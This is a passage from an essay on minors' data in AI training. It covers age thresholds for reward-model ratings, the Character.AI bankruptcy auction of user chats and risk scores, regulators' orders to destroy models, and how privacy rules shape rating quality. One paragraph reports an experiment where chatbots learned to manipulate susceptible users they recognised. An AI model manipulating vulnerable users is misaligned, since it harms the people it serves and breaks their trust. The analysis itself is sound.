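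A threshold for classifying users as minors may suit safety but not training. When a user's age is uncertain, a company may sensibly choose the teen version, because wrongly restricting an adult usually does less harm than wrongly exposing a child. That reason doesn't apply to the weights in a reward model. A developer could instead store the estimated probability that a rater is a minor and use it when fitting the model, rather than treating a rater of uncertain age as definitely a teenager.

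The teen version also changes the answers that people rate. If ChatGPT for Teens detects that a student is trying to avoid doing an assignment, it redirects them to a mode that asks guiding questions. A thumbs-down in that mode could mean that the student wanted the essay, that the questions were unhelpful, or that an adult was annoyed at being mistaken for a child. Because adults in the ordinary version would be rating different answers, comparing the two groups' approval rates would not show whether their preferences differ.

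### The Character.AI auction

Insolvent companies find it harder to keep their privacy promises. Character.AI, a service where people create and chat with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, when it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (2026) that the company had stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025, but it still held old chats.

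The company put its assets up for sale in two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a licence to some of the technology. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) says the licence excluded the app and users' chat histories. The other part included the app, the AI models and the user data. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a newly formed company, made the opening bid for that part, offering $10 million in cash and agreeing to take on some liabilities.

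Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale of Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) summarises their filing. The attorneys general said the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. They said users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with characters posing as therapists and doctors, and that each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address. The data also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged.

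According to the attorneys general, the proposed terms would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policy, resell the data and refuse requests to delete it. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale. According to Jones, in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (2026), they also wanted to exclude models trained on certain kinds of sensitive data.

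The risk scores could have been especially valuable or dangerous if a careless buyer had acquired them. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to manipulate a few susceptible users they recognised from descriptions. Training on chats labelled with risk scores could give a chatbot much the same information directly. Nobody has shown that Character.AI or any bidder planned to do this.

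Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The attorneys general disagreed, quoting the policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." In a filing quoted in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026), they also argued that state law barred the sale of personal information, particularly chats that users had created as minors.

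Both positions have some legal support. California's privacy law does not treat a transfer in bankruptcy as a sale if the buyer takes over all or part of the business and uses the information consistently with that law. This favours a buyer who keeps the service running under the old rules. It also makes the coalition's complaint about missing safeguards more important than the word "sell". US bankruptcy law also limits sales that would break a company's privacy promises. A judge can approve such a sale only after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed and only if the sale would not clearly violate other laws. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, appointed an ombudsman on 18 November.

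Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won its licence for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would continue to run the service and that the transfer would exclude under-18 users' accounts and associated data. The court still has to approve both sales and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

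The final terms suggest that some privacy obligations can survive bankruptcy, at least in a case where 42 attorneys general objected. Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had been more pessimistic, describing bankruptcy as a way to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", according to EPIC's *AI Weekly*. The cash price more than doubled even though the terms excluded minors' accounts, so the business was evidently worth buying without them.

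Still, "under-18 users" may not include everyone whose childhood chats are in the database. 凤凰网's *一度与GPT齐名的公司，差点把2100万个账户的隐私偷偷卖了* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, says 2.1 million is the number of accounts with a declared age under 18 as of March 2025. If those ages were spread evenly from 13 to 17, about a third of the users, or roughly 700,000, would have turned 18 by the auction. If Character.AI applied the exclusion by current age, the buyer would receive their chats. It would also receive the chats of any 14-year-old who had claimed to be 20. The attorneys general avoided the problem of users turning 18 by asking about chats people created as minors, whatever their age now.

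The sale also includes the AI models. Jones cites Character.AI's documentation, which says that the company trains its models on users' interactions. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that the company failed to get verifiable parental consent for children under 13, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this. These are allegations, not court findings. If minors' chats did influence the models, leaving the original records out of the sale would not remove that influence.

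### Orders to destroy models

US regulators have already ordered companies to destroy models built on improperly obtained data. The attorneys general cited two such cases, which Jones describes. A 2022 order required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy certain children's data, along with any models or algorithms built with personal information from under-13s in the Kurbo programme. The FTC's order against Everalbum, which ran a photo app, required the company to destroy models and algorithms built with its users' biometric information.

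These orders required more than deleting records because the companies had already turned the data into something useful. In the example with the finished essay, the explanation leads by about 1.3 points in the reward model when biased adolescents supply a fifth of the labels, compared with 2 points when adults supply them all. Deleting the adolescents' labels from a server leaves the lead at 1.3 points. To remove the labels' effect, the developer has to fit the reward model again without them and then retrain any chatbot that was trained on the old scores.

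The Kurbo order depended on the rule for under-13s, so it offers little direct help to a 15-year-old. Everalbum may be more relevant. The FTC alleged that the company misled people about its use of facial recognition and about deleting their photos, and deception is illegal whatever the victim's age. A chatbot company that trained on teenagers' ratings after telling them it would not could face a similar demand. A company that disclosed the practice in its help pages would be in a much stronger position.

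European regulators could reach a similar result under the GDPR. Jones notes that the European Data Protection Board has identified deleting a model as a possible remedy for unlawful use of personal data. Jones also notes that European authorities have warned that people can sometimes recover personal information from a trained model. That warning seems more relevant to a chatbot trained on whole conversations than to a reward model that outputs only a score.

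Regulators deciding whether to order a company to destroy a model could reasonably consider how much unlawful data the company used, whether it knew the data was unlawful, and whether retraining is feasible. If one unlawful rating in a million were enough to require destruction, companies could lose models over data that had no detectable effect on the models' behaviour. Requiring proof of such an effect would let companies keep almost any model, because the effect of one student's ratings is usually impossible to isolate.

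Any such judgment depends on records. According to the states, whom Jones cites, the company had assured Smirks and Pangs that it documented the sources of the training data it was transferring for each model, along with the relevant consents and policies. Jones argues that someone should review this documentation before any sale. A court would need good records to single out the models trained on minors' chats. Otherwise, it would have to choose between destroying models that may be lawful and approving the sale of models that may be unlawful.

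### How the rules affect the quality of ratings

These rules can affect the quality of the data, because they determine which ratings a developer keeps and what the developer knows about the people who gave them. None of the rules addresses whether a rating is good evidence of what a student wants.

| Rule or practice | What it mainly protects | Effect on ratings as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for under-13s | Consent | Over-represents children whose parents respond to requests |
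| Separate consent for AI training by third parties | Privacy and consent | May leave the service's own reward model unchanged |
| Training switch on linked teen accounts | Consent, if parents notice it | Depends on the default and on which parents change it |
| Removing user IDs from feedback | Privacy | Makes it harder to measure a rater's consistency |
| Leaving minors' accounts out of a sale | Privacy | Leaves existing models unchanged |
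| Destroying models built on unlawful data | Consent, after a violation | Removes the influence of careful and careless ratings alike |

Privacy and signal quality conflict most directly over user IDs. Anthropic removes the ID from feedback and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. This helps protect the privacy of a student who has written about an eating disorder, but a developer can't check whether that student gives the same rating twice without linking at least two ratings to the same person.

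A developer doesn't need a name or a full history to measure consistency or adjust for age, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. A company could calculate a consistency score, attach it to each rating along with a broad age band, and then delete the ID. Even then, a rare combination of age, school subject and writing style might still identify somebody.

Consent can distort a dataset even when a company obtains it properly. Parents who turn training off may be more cautious or better informed than other parents, and their children may use chatbots differently. If students who want explanations tend to have parents who opt out, the remaining ratings will make teenagers in general look keener on finished essays than they are. Rather than override parents' decisions, a developer could survey a small, representative group of families who agree to take part and use the results to adjust how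 much weight each rating gets.

A recruited panel, like the one in the study proposed earlier, would avoid several other legal problems. Researchers would know the participants' ages, could explain exactly how the ratings would be used, and could ask both the teenager and a parent for consent. They could also use prepared questions about photosynthesis instead of private chats. The panel would still miss students who refuse to join studies, and participants who know that researchers are watching may choose more virtuously than they would in private. Even with these limits, a developer could learn a good deal about teenagers' preferences from a panel.
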